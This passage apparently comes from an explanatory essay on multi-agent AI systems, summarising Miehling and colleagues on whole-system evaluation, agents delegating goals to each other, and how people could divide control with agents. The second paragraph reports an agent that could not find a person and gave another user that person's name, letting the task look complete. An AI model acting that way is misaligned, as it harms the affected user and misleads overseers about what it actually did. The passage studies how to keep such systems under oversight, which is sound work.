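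Miehling and colleagues argue that developers should assess the whole system in either case. They think the current focus on individual models leads people to underestimate what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. A system can respond to its environment more flexibly than any of its components if those components have tools, keep records and pass information to each other. Much of their support comes from research on humans, and they don't claim that such abilities will appear automatically. Anthropic's experience supports assessing the whole system, since small changes to the lead model changed the workers' behavior unpredictably. Riedl's games do too, because testing GPT-4.1 by itself would not have revealed how ten copies would coordinate.

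The most specific concern Miehling and colleagues raise is that agents can set goals for each other. In a team of two, one agent may choose the means to a user's goal and assign part of the work to the other as that agent's goal. The pair then has some freedom to set goals as well as to choose means. The user's request still limits the final result, but it has less influence on the steps in between as the chain of delegation gets longer. Miehling and colleagues cite an agent in a simulated workplace that couldn't find the person it was looking for, so it gave another user that person's name. If that agent had been a worker in a larger team, its orchestrator might have seen only that the task was complete. An orchestrator using A2A would be in this position, since the protocol hides how another agent does its work.

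People are too slow to check every goal that agents give each other, and an agent that monitored the others would itself need checking. Miehling and colleagues suggest dividing control in advance. Agents would make routine and urgent decisions whose risks are limited, while people would keep long-term choices, new kinds of task that require value judgements, and anything with serious or irreversible risks. They warn that many low-risk decisions can still add up to a large risk. For example, if forty workers may each spend 50 euros without asking, the team can spend 2,000 euros that nobody approved.
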